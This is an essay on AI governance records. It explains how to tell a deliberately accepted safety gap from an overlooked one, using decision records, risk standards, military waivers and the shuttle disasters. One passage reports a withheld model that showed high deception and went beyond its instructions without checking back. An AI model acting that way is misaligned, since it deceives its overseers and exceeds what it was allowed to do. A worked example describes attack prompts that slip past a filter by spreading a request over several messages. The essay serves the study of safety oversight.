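# Distinguishing Deliberate Risk Acceptance from Oversight in AI Governance Records

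## Why an unmet safety criterion can mean different things

Before releasing a new model, an AI company normally checks the model and its safeguards against safety criteria, which are test results, safeguards or procedures that the company or a law has required in advance. One criterion might require the model to refuse nearly every request for help with making a biological weapon, and another might require outside experts to spend a set time trying to get round those refusals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of what developers promise for their most advanced models, lists commitments to test at stated times and to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the matching safeguards are ready. A criterion is unmet if the model failed the test, nobody ran the test, or the work was still incomplete when the model was released.

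An unmet criterion sometimes stops a release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. This case is easy to interpret because the company named the shortfall and acted on it. An unmet criterion is harder to interpret when the model was released anyway. Someone who opens the file a year later finds a requirement, a result that falls short of it and a release date, but cannot tell whether a manager saw the gap and accepted the risk or everybody missed it.

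"Oversight" can mean missing something, but it can also mean watching over something, which is nearly the opposite. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the word in the second sense when it describes how a committee of the board "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions about safeguards. From here on, "oversight" refers only to a failure to notice or consider something, and "supervision" refers to watching over it.

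### Residual risk, and why the standard is seldom zero

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Safety engineers remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. The risk owner, who is accountable for the residual risk, then decides whether to accept it or reduce it further. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this order to an AI model that has learned about weapons from its training data. The data is so large that developers cannot remove this knowledge completely, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, they add another safeguard for the requests that the model fails to refuse. The paper's example of a risk that an owner might knowingly accept is that refusal training can also make a model more inclined to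 flatter its users.

Hardly anyone uses zero risk as the standard, though it would be simpler. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, warns that trying to eliminate all negative risk can be counterproductive, because some incidents will happen regardless and the attempt wastes resources needed for more serious risks. But where catastrophic risks are present, the same guidance calls for development and deployment to stop until people can manage those risks sufficiently.

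Older industries often set numerical limits on the risk that may remain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For risks between two such limits, British practice follows the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which requires the risk owner to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

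AI developers make the same kind of choice, mostly without quantifying the risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that might release a model while accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone malicious obtains a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. They thought such estimates were too unreliable to decide releases, and advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are specified model abilities that call for specified safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still use capability thresholds, though inconsistently. Some treat reaching a threshold as a reason to withhold the model, others as a reason to add safeguards, and they often leave out the safety margin that would allow for errors in testing.

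Whatever the criteria, the textbook sequence is to set them first, compare the model with them, and, if it doesn't meet them, reduce the risk and reassess. Under Commitment 4 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatory companies agree to do something similar. They specify what risk is acceptable, determine whether the model's risk is acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed.

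An unmet criterion and an unacceptable risk are separate findings. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may deploy a model only if its residual risk is within acceptable levels, after adding safeguards if necessary. The company documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If one safeguard is missing, the residual risk may still be acceptable because other safeguards make up for it. A model may also pass every test and still carry a risk that nobody tested for. The person who decides on a release must therefore use judgment when a criterion is unmet, and going ahead is not in itself misconduct. If that person is entitled to decide and knows that a stated risk remains, the decision to go ahead is a risk acceptance.

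### Six histories behind one gap

In a hypothetical case, a developer's policy requires two weeks of outside testing of the safeguards against weapons requests, but the company releases the model after outside testers have worked for five days. At least six explanations are possible.

In the simplest case, someone recorded a decision to accept the gap. The head of safety reads the five-day results, judges that nine more days would add little, and signs a dated note saying so the day before the release. A note establishes this history if it was written before the release, names the gap, and comes from someone with the authority to accept it. A signature on a general launch approval is much weaker evidence, because the signer may not have read the page with the testing dates.

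Acceptance can also go unrecorded, as when the same head of safety makes the same judgement on a phone call and nobody takes notes. This case differs from the first history only in that no record was made at the time of the decision. A memo written three months later is a poor substitute because its author already knows how the release turned out. Investigators then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a message about the shortfall that she answered or the matching recollections of two people on the call. It is usually easier to prove from such evidence that she knew about the shortfall than that she decided to accept it. She may have read the message, meant to come back to it, and not done so before the release.

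In another version, the head of safety never learns that the testers left early. The engineer who manages them knows, but the summary sent up to her omits the dates. The engineer may well have thought the gap harmless, but that does not count as risk acceptance, because the engineer had no authority to accept risk on the company's behalf. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls surprises of this type "unknown knowns", where others have the knowledge and the people assessing the risk do not. Organisations had this problem long before AI. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, studied public inquiries into three major disasters and found common causes that included rigid institutional beliefs and the neglect of complaints from outside. A reviewer can look for staff messages that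 mention a gap missing from the decision papers.

It is also possible that nobody noticed the shortfall. The testers' invoice for five days may be in one folder and the policy requiring two weeks in another, and no one compared them. A single message from before the release in which any employee mentions the shortfall is enough to rule this explanation out. Confirming it is much harder, because finding no such message is weak evidence unless the search covered the channels where staff would have discussed the testing, and they may also have discussed it in person. Aven distinguishes unknown unknowns from surprises that somebody could have foreseen. An unnoticed shortfall is closer to the second, because the company wrote the two-week rule and so knew what to look for, and anyone who compared the invoice with the policy could have found the gap quickly.

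A reviewer may also wrongly believe that the criterion was met. For example, they might see two test reports dated two weeks apart, mistake them for the start and end of one continuous test, and tick the box. This leaves an incorrect positive entry on the review form, whereas a criterion that everyone overlooked has a blank entry or does not appear on the form at all. The material supporting the entry helps to show whether the mistake was honest.

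Tests of what a model can do are unusually prone to this kind of error, because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that safety arguments for AI tend to rest on the developer being unable to find anything wrong with the model at release. A company that reasons this way can mark every criterion as met and be mistaken about several of them. It has not accepted the risk, because nobody there believed that the risk remained.

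Last, the criterion itself may have changed. If someone edits the policy three weeks before the release, from "two weeks" to "a suitable period", five days of testing will now pass. A reader who has only the final version will find no unmet criterion. The reviewer's entry is correct under the new wording, so distinguishing this case from a mistaken tick requires the earlier versions, the date of the edit and the name of whoever approved it. Many edits are innocent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which anticipates that public evidence may show that models beyond its current thresholds are safe. A change on that ground needs the board's approval, with input from outside advisers. An open change of this sort comes close to a recorded acceptance. An edit is suspicious if the person who made it had already seen the new model's results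 and gave no reason.

Real files will often show both oversight and acceptance. A team may overlook a gap at release, discover it a month later and keep the model deployed. The oversight has then become an acceptance, and an investigator has to date both. An oversight can also arise from several acceptances. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers' frameworks mostly address risks one at a time and leave the combined risk out or implicit. A manager could sign five notes, each sensibly accepting one small gap, at a company where nobody ever assessed the combined risk.

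### What depends on the answer

It matters which history lies behind an unmet criterion because each calls for a different repair, and a company that misreads the history will probably spend its effort on the wrong one. If nobody noticed the gap, the company needs better detection, perhaps a form with a line for every criterion and a second reader who checks the dates. If the engineer knew and the head of safety did not, detection worked and the reporting line failed. If the head of safety knew the facts and accepted a risk she should have refused, a longer form would not change her decision. Training or an independent challenge might improve her judgement, or the company might limit her authority so that gaps above a certain size go to somebody else. If the decision rested on false beliefs, the company should look at the quality of its tests. If someone quietly reworded the policy, it should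 look at who may edit it.

The distinction between deliberate acceptance and oversight is a less reliable guide to blame than to repair. A knowing decision is often worse than an ignorant one, but not always. Suppose a manager accepts a serious risk to the public in order to launch a week before a competitor, and documents the choice perfectly. The acceptance is deliberate and recorded, but it is also unreasonable. Now suppose a careful team follows a sound procedure and misses a flaw that no test known at the time would have revealed. Most people would excuse that oversight. An acceptance can also meet the ALARP standard comfortably, and an oversight can come from people who never opened their own policy. Knowing which occurred tells a reviewer what to ask next. The reviewer can ask whether the reasons for an acceptance were good enough given what the decision-maker knew, or, for an oversight,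 whether someone should have looked and how hard looking would have been.

Distinguishing deliberate risk acceptance from oversight is open to a fair objection. People harmed by a release suffer the same harm either way, and judging oversights less harshly gives managers a real incentive not to ask questions. Treating failure to look as a fault in itself weakens that incentive considerably, and judging whether someone failed to look requires much the same evidence as distinguishing deliberate acceptance from oversight.

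Whether a developer deliberately accepted a risk or overlooked it affects how far the public, who see little of the record, can trust it. Outsiders can dispute a company's stated reasons for accepting a risk, but they have little to dispute if it says nothing. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over its models. If the allegation is right, an outsider still could not tell from the absence alone whether the company had skipped the assessments, had completed them and kept them private, or had concluded that the commitment did not apply. Two weeks later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be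 required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It said it is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

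## What a decision record must contain

Software engineering has a simple model for a record that lets readers tell an accepted gap from an overlooked one. Newcomers to a software project often find a design choice that looks wrong, and nobody remembers why it was made. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), the programmer Michael Nygard pointed out that they can then only keep or change the choice without knowing the reason for it, and that either may do damage.

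He proposed the architecture decision record, a text file of one or two pages for each significant decision. The "context" section describes the facts and competing pressures in neutral language. The "decision" section states what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will". The "status" line reads "proposed", "accepted" or, later, "superseded". The "consequences" section lists everything the team expects to follow from the decision, including drawbacks.

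Nygard's filing rules are as useful as his headings to someone investigating a release. A team following them numbers its records in sequence and never reuses a number, so a deleted record leaves a visible gap. When the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. An AI company that did the same with safety decisions could withdraw a risk acceptance in May and still have evidence that it was in force in March.

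Nygard's experience with the format was limited to about three months of use and six to ten developers, who all said they appreciated the context. He also designed it to explain decisions to future colleagues, not to establish who knew what, and it has no heading for the date, the decision-maker or the test results. Programmers can usually recover the date and author from version control, which logs each change to a file, but a release decision that exists only in a slide deck has no such log. *Architecture Decision Record*, a later guide to the format, credits Nygard with the term but not with the idea of a decision log, and recommends considering such short records outside software too.

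### What existing standards require

Information-security teams often keep accepted risks in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. SaltyCloud's *Managing an IT Security Risk Register, 2025 Complete Guide*, a software vendor's handbook, attributes its register's columns to a NIST report. The current edition of that report is *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025). The handbook's sample row has an owner (the IT security manager), a response ("mitigate", by adding a second login check), a cost of $12,000 and a status ("in progress"). If the owner had chosen "accept", the row would show that someone had decided to live with the risk.

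Such a row is still weak evidence about a release. Staff update registers in place, so unless the software keeps old versions, a row that reads "accept" today does not show what it contained on release day. Registers also feed into summaries for people higher up, and entries tend to get shorter on the way. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) describes how staff add priorities and responses to a cybersecurity register to support a register for the whole enterprise. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) treats technology registers as input to an enterprise risk profile. A test result may reach executives as "misuse: medium, accepted", and an executive can approve that line without seeing the original number.

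Many organisations also use a risk acceptance form, which covers a single risk that somebody wants to leave untreated. It typically describes the risk and any safeguards that partly make up for not treating it, and the risk owner signs the form.

To conform to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, an organisation must have its risk owners approve its risk treatment plan and accept the residual risks (clause 6.1.3 of the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27001*, 2022). It must first identify those owners and set criteria for accepting risk. It must also list the controls it considers necessary and state whether it has implemented them. A necessary control that is missing should therefore be listed as not implemented, which makes it harder to overlook.

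The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, is looser on both points. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), also identical to the international text, requires acceptance of residual risks from "the designated management", who need not be the people answerable for those risks. The organisation must justify which controls it includes and excludes, but the clause does not require it to list those in place. Guidance in an annex addresses unmet criteria more directly. It recommends release criteria, which can include test results and sign-offs, and a process for handling exceptions to policy. If the system cannot meet its documented evaluation criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies and work out how to address the effects on people. The annex uses "should" for these recommendations rather than the "shall"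 of the acceptance clause.

Both standards require organisations to keep records of how they treat risks and of the results. An unmet criterion may also count as a "nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and the organisation must then keep evidence of its nature and of any action taken. But neither standard's acceptance clause requires a reason, a list of rejected options, a note of dissent or an end date. A signed plan with one line for each residual risk therefore seems to satisfy the wording of both clauses.

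NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US agency's voluntary framework for AI risk, addresses the subject in several items. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. This is separate from the framework's initial go/no-go decision, which comes after the organisation has mapped the system's context and possible impacts but before it has measured the risks. MANAGE 1.1 does not mention documentation. MANAGE 1.4 calls for documenting residual risks to "downstream acquirers" and end users. Read literally, that omits the people most exposed to a biological weapon, who neither bought nor used the model. An organisation could follow both items and still have no record connecting its decision to proceed to the risks that remained.

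Other items in the framework narrow this gap. MANAGE 1.3 calls for documented responses to high-priority risks and lists acceptance as an option. MEASURE 1.1 calls for documentation of risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure, which covers a test that nobody ran. The companion playbook, NIST's *Manage*, also suggests marking which residual risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of these topics relates to the acceptance items.

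### The fields, and what each rules out

None of these texts requires enough for a record to show whether a company accepted a gap or missed it. The record should begin with the criterion, copied word for word as it stood on the day of the decision, so that readers can still see the original if the company later rewords it. The record should also give the policy's version number and the date the criterion last changed, because the copy alone wouldn't reveal that someone had softened the criterion a few weeks before the release.

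The record should give the measured result next to the criterion and state plainly whether the result meets it. Someone who writes "91%, required 95%, not met" did not believe that the model had passed, which rules out a mistaken tick. The entry should also include the size of the test. A filter that truly blocks 95% of attack prompts will still let through nine or more of 100 randomly chosen ones about one time in sixteen, so a score of 91% might be bad luck. With 2,000 prompts, the same filter should let through about 100, give or take 10, so luck would not be a serious explanation for 180. If there is no result, the author should write "not run" or "not received", since a blank may only mean that the author forgot the field.

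The record should also give the date the result became known and the names of those who knew. A date before the release shows that someone had noticed the result. If the names include the person who accepted the risk, the record also rules out the case where an engineer knew but the head of safety did not. A link to the message that reported the result is better evidence than a date typed from memory, because a reader can open the message.

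A manager can know about a gap without deciding to accept it, so the record should also list the options she rejected. These are the best evidence that she made a decision. If she compared a two-week delay with a smaller release and rejected both, she did not go ahead by default. Her reason for going ahead is also evidence of a decision, but only if it refers to the gap. A manager who had never heard of the gap could still write "The benefits outweigh the risks."

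The record also needs the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date they signed. A signature dated before release, on a page that describes the gap, shows that the risk was accepted in writing. If the company's rules allowed the signer to accept a risk of that size, it also shows that the acceptance was authorized. If a committee decided, the record should list who was present and who had the final word, not just the committee's name.

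Recorded dissent is unusually good evidence that the person accepting a risk knew about it, but it is easy to leave out. A colleague who objected in writing before the release had no reason to make the decision look tidy, and if she sent the objection to the person accepting the risk, that person can hardly claim ignorance. An empty dissent field doesn't show whether anyone objected or was even asked. An entry such as "None; asked the testing and security leads on 9 March" at least shows that somebody looked for objections.

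Conditions are what must happen for the acceptance to hold, such as a repeat test within a month. They are evidence that the approver didn't tick the box by mistake, since nobody who thought the model had passed would require a repeat test to address a gap. The expiry date mostly matters after the release. Once it has passed, the acceptance no longer covers the gap. If the model is still in use and nobody has renewed the acceptance, a reviewer has to ask again whether someone knowingly decided to continue or nobody noticed the date had passed.

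### A release with twelve criteria

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 12 March 2026 under a policy with 12 safety criteria, and meets nine of them. Criterion A requires a filter to block at least 95% of a set of attack prompts, but the filter blocked 91%. Criterion B requires a report from outside testers, which has not arrived. Criterion C requires an evaluation of whether the system that monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour can keep up with the expected traffic, but nobody ran the evaluation.

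A full record for A could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | Decision 41. Accepted. Replaces no earlier decision. |
| Criterion | "Before release, the filter must block at least 95% of the prompts in the attack set." Release policy, version 3.2; wording unchanged since 1 October 2025. |
| Result | The filter blocked 1,820 of 2,000 prompts (91%). Not met. Of the 180 that got through, 131 spread the request over several messages. |
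| Known since | The test ended on 5 March. Paul Tran, who ran it, e-mailed the result to Ines Haverkamp on 6 March, and she replied that afternoon (message linked). |
| Decision | We will release on 12 March with the filter as it is. |
| Options rejected | Delay for two weeks and retrain the filter. Use the filter's stricter setting, which blocked 96% but also refused 7% of harmless chemistry questions. |
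| Reason | In the same test, account monitoring flagged 160 of the 180 prompts that passed the filter. Neither safeguard caught the other 20 (1% of all prompts). I consider that tolerable for four weeks while we retrain the filter. |
| Accepted by | Ines Haverkamp, head of safety, under section 6 of the release policy. Signed 10 March 2026. |
| Dissent | Joan Brody, head of misuse testing, would delay: "Monitoring flags the account after the model has already answered. And we never ran C, so we don't know that it copes with full traffic." |
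| Conditions | Staff review each flagged account within four hours. Tran tests the retrained filter by 2 April. Haverkamp withdraws the model if a weekly test falls below 90%. |
| Expiry | 9 April 2026, or sooner if the model or the filter changes. Covers criterion A only. |

This fits on about a page. If the dates and the linked message are genuine, a reader in 2027 cannot reasonably conclude that Haverkamp overlooked the shortfall or thought the filter had passed. The reader may well think she decided badly, because an attacker might need only one answer, in which case flagging the account afterwards would be too late, as Brody told her.

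Now suppose that the file contains only this: "10 March 2026. Risks reviewed, approved to ship. I. Haverkamp." The note may be true, and it proves that Haverkamp approved the release two days before it happened, but it does not prove she knew that the 91% result fell short of the requirement. Tran might have sent her a summary without the figure, or she might have seen the figure and misremembered the requirement as 90%. Perhaps nobody had compared the result with the policy, or the policy had been different a month earlier. An investigator who found Tran's e-mail and Haverkamp's reply could establish that she knew of the shortfall, but would still have to infer that she had weighed it and decided to accept it.

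The vague note also causes trouble later. It contains no conditions, so a team that never retrains the filter has broken no written promise. It has no end date, so a manager could cite it a year later when the filter is blocking only 80%. If someone then does harm by spreading a request over several messages, Haverkamp and her critics can disagree about whether she had considered that specific technique, and the note won't show who is right.

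It also lumps together three gaps, although the company knows very different things about each. For A, the company knows how large the shortfall is. For B, the outside testers may already have a result that the company lacks. The record for B should give the date they finished, anything they have reported informally, the date the report is due, and the findings that would lead the company to withdraw the model. Without that last entry, Haverkamp would be agreeing in advance to whatever the report contains.

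No result exists for C, and the record has to explain why. Brody's team may have cancelled the evaluation in February to free computers for other work. That would be a decision and should have its own record. Or nobody may have scheduled the evaluation, and Tran noticed on 9 March. In that case, the gap began as an oversight and became a deliberate acceptance only when Haverkamp agreed to release without the evaluation. Her record should give both dates and should not present the gap as planned.

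Nygard's rule of one decision per record suggests a separate record for each of the three gaps, but the gaps are connected. Haverkamp accepted A because monitoring would catch most of what the filter missed, and C was the evaluation that would have shown whether monitoring works under full traffic. If monitoring catches only 80 attempts in real use, instead of the 160 it caught in the test, then 100 attempts in 2,000 get past both safeguards. That is 5%, five times the rate on which she based her decision. The company therefore needs a further record for the release as a whole that lists the three acceptances and explains why they are tolerable together. This record would also give a later checker a starting point for comparing all 12 criteria with the decisions on file. A tally such as "nine of twelve met" is no substitute, because a pass on one criterion does not make up for a failure on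 another unless somebody can explain how.

### Stating doubts in a safety case

A safety case, the kind of structured argument OpenAI says it is working towards, can help with that explanation. Its author starts with the claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. In the example, the main claim might be that the release adds no more than a stated amount of risk from people seeking weapons. Three smaller claims could support it: the filter stops most harmful requests, monitoring catches most of the others, and staff close the accounts before users can do much with the answers. The test with 2,000 prompts is evidence for the claim about the filter. It is also some evidence for the claim about monitoring, though only at test volume. The only support so far for the claim about staff is a promise to review accounts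 within four hours.

Once the argument is laid out like this, the author can attach each doubt to the part it threatens. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a "defeater". One defeater for the claim about monitoring is that nobody has evaluated monitoring at full traffic. Brody's other objection is that monitoring acts only after the model has answered, and a single answer might be all an attacker needs. This objection challenges the step from the smaller claims to the conclusion, which could be false even if all of those claims are true. More tests of the filter would therefore not resolve it, and the company would have to show that one answer is of little use to an attacker or make monitoring fast enough to hold the answer back.

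For each defeater, or doubt about the conclusion, the author records whether evidence has answered it, reduced it or left it open, and how much the conclusion would weaken if the doubt proved correct. The 5% figure is an estimate of this effect. The risk owner is being asked to accept the defeaters that remain open.

Some doubts remain however long the company works, above all the possibility of an attack that no tester thought of. An argument from having found nothing wrong, the kind that Feakins and colleagues criticised, is only as good as the search behind it. The case should therefore state how many testers took part, how long they searched, and what access they had to the model. Without these details, a reader cannot judge a claim such as "Our testers found no way past both safeguards", which is much weaker after five days of testing than after two weeks.

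A safety case gives the reason for a decision but is not the decision. An unsigned case with open defeaters (unresolved doubts) shows that its author knew of them, but doesn't show that anyone entitled to accept them did so. A signature adds little if the author removed the doubts before the risk owner saw the case. People who write safety cases often want the release to go ahead, and in a 200-page document they can disclose a serious doubt without anyone senior noticing it. Nygard remarked in the Cognitect post that nobody reads large documents. He was writing about software specifications, but the point applies here too. The page that the risk owner signs should therefore list the open doubts and link to the rest.

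## Who may accept a risk, and for how long

Ines Haverkamp, the head of safety in the twelve-criteria example, signed her acceptance "under section 6 of the release policy". Without such a rule, a reader could establish that she knew about the filter's shortfall, but not that she had the authority to accept it. Armed forces and space agencies often handle this through waivers, which give formal permission not to meet a particular requirement, usually for one case and a limited time. One signature often covers both a waiver and a risk acceptance, but the waiver excuses the missed requirement, while the acceptance deals with the danger that remains. A manager can waive a report's deadline when the delay endangers nobody, and can accept a danger that no requirement mentions.

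### From request to renewal

The process starts when a team that cannot meet a requirement requests a waiver. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, provides a template request for US agencies that use AI in hiring. The agency states which safeguard it wants to skip, why, which other controls will stay in place, and the waiver's proposed scope and duration.

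Someone outside the team then assesses the request by estimating the risk if the requirement is not met and checking that the proposed substitute works. In Haverkamp's case, that would have meant evaluating account monitoring at full traffic.

The request and the assessment go to an approver, who should be more senior when the risk is greater. A project manager has a launch date to meet and is badly placed to judge a danger that falls mostly on other people. A more senior official can also find the money or time to fix the problem, which a project manager often cannot. But senior officials know less about the technical details and depend heavily on the assessment.

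An approver who accepts a risk will normally set conditions and an end date. When that date arrives, the team must meet the requirement, stop using the system or apply again. A renewal should be a new decision, with evidence of what the team has done since the last one. Automatic renewal in effect abolishes the requirement without anyone deciding to do so.

### Matching the approver to the risk

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, ties the approver's rank to the size of the risk. Hazards from AI and autonomous weapons fall within its scope, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the worst credible accident and by its probability over the life of the system. The two ratings together give a risk level:

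| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Department instructions then assign the decision by risk level. The program manager may accept medium and low risks. The program executive officer, who runs a group of related programs, may accept serious risks. Only the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a military service or defence agency, may accept high risks. The official must have accepted the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

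The probability rating can determine who may accept a risk. Suppose a fault could kill someone and engineers rate it "remote", which in the standard's suggested figures means a chance between one in a million and one in a thousand. The risk is serious, and the program manager cannot accept it. If the engineers revise the rating to "improbable", the risk becomes medium and the program manager can accept it. A manager who wants to keep the decision therefore has a reason to argue for the lower rating.

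The standard, as AcqNotes quotes it, requires a program to use the standard definitions unless the department has formally approved others. It also requires a representative of the users to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The users are the people who will operate the equipment, so some of those exposed to the danger have a voice in the decision. An AI company has no obvious equivalent, because nobody signs on behalf of the outsiders whom a misused model might harm.

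The standard treats software differently because, as it acknowledges, nobody can reliably estimate how often a software function will fail. Engineers classify software by how much control it has over a dangerous function, and the classification determines how much analysis and testing they must do. If software has autonomous control over something that could kill, and the team has not finished that work, the risk counts as high. An AI developer could apply the same rule to criterion C, the monitoring evaluation that nobody ran. The decision would automatically go to a more senior person, and no one would have to guess how dangerous the omission was. If risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to use for release decisions, as Koessler and colleagues thought, they are probably also too unreliable to use for choosing who should approve a release.

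An acceptance under MIL-STD-882E lasts only while the facts behind it hold. If accident reports or feedback show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on the standard, also sets out separate acceptance scenarios for testing, fielding and the period after fielding. This kind of rule suits systems that change, but it works only if somebody notices the change. A fixed end date also prompts a review of waivers that everyone has forgotten, though busy staff may renew them out of habit. An organisation worried about oversight therefore needs both fixed end dates and a rule that new facts require a new acceptance.

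### Challenger and the six waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage from an earlier flight showed that a primary seal had failed, NASA placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed, which barred each flight until somebody resolved the problem or lifted the constraint.

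Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint six times in a row, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. He did so openly. Testimony to the Commission described a problem report with an entry for each of the six flights. The first entry gave technical reasons, including a leak check and tests in which O-rings had survived erosion. On the last page, someone had written by hand that the project manager could lift the constraint.

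Jesse Moore, two levels above Mulloy, chaired the final review of whether Challenger was ready to fly. Neither he nor Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager between them, knew about the constraint or any of the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" and that the review records would confirm it. The Rogers Commission went through several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight and found no mention of the O-ring problem.

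The project's records therefore showed that the gap had been accepted, but the people who approved the launch did not know the gap existed. The commission found that no system had required all levels of management to consider launch constraints and their waivers.

A risk matrix might not have helped, because project managers believed the O-rings had ample margin and could have rated a fatal failure "improbable" and kept the decision for themselves. A rule that every waiver on a Criticality 1 part must go to the top would have worked better because it would not have depended on their estimate, but somebody would still have had to follow it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice that night. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior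 at Marshall, told the commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich's level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that Moore and his colleagues would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Columbia and the waivers nobody reopened

Seventeen years later, NASA had many more waivers. The shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, also with seven people aboard, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined NASA's waivers as well as the foam strike. The shuttle had 4,222 items in the most critical categories, where a failure could mean the loss of the vehicle and crew, and 3,233 of them (about 77%) had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, had not been reviewed in ten years, which the board took as a sign that NASA was not actively monitoring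 changes in risk.

The newspaper *Florida Today* counted 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice the number in place when Challenger was lost in 1986, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, an article on Space.com. This total differs from the board's, presumably because the two counts used different definitions, so the board's figure should not be combined with the newspaper's comparison with 1986.

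Having so many waivers does not necessarily mean NASA was careless. One board member called Columbia's waivers "a pretty deep stack" in an interview with Time, but added that many were legitimate and that every launch would have some. The age of the waivers is more troubling. An engineer who approved one in 1990 may have had excellent reasons. By 2003 the part had aged, the shuttle had flown many more missions and the engineer had perhaps retired. If nobody had reviewed the waiver since, NASA could not know whether those reasons still held. A risk acceptance that nobody reviews gradually becomes an oversight, even though the signed record does not change.

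Some acceptances had been poorly supported from the start. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". NASA later cleared out many of its old waivers. Wayne Hale, a deputy manager of the shuttle program, told Space.com that the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on real problems.

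### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how careful people come to accept so much risk. Her term "normalization of deviance" describes how a group starts to treat as normal a result that its own standards once ruled out. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, summarises the book she published ten years after the Challenger accident.

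At NASA this happened in a repeating sequence. A shuttle returned with damaged O-rings, and engineers formally acknowledged that the risk had increased. They studied the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable and recorded that conclusion, and the next shuttle flew. When that one came back damaged too, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted. The designers had not expected any erosion, but after enough flights a certain amount looked ordinary. In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not, as was popularly believed, knowingly gamble with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Following those rules produced a written record of decisions that looked reasonable.

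Haverkamp's company could drift in the same way. In March she accepts a filter that blocks 91% of attack prompts instead of the required 95%. In June the next model's filter blocks 89%, and the note describes this as two points below the last approved release. In September the figure falls three more points, to 86%. All three notes are accurate and complete, and a reviewer who reads any one of them will find a deliberate acceptance. But the share of prompts that get through has risen from the permitted 5% to 14%, nearly three times as many, and the company has overlooked this total increase because it recorded only the individual steps.

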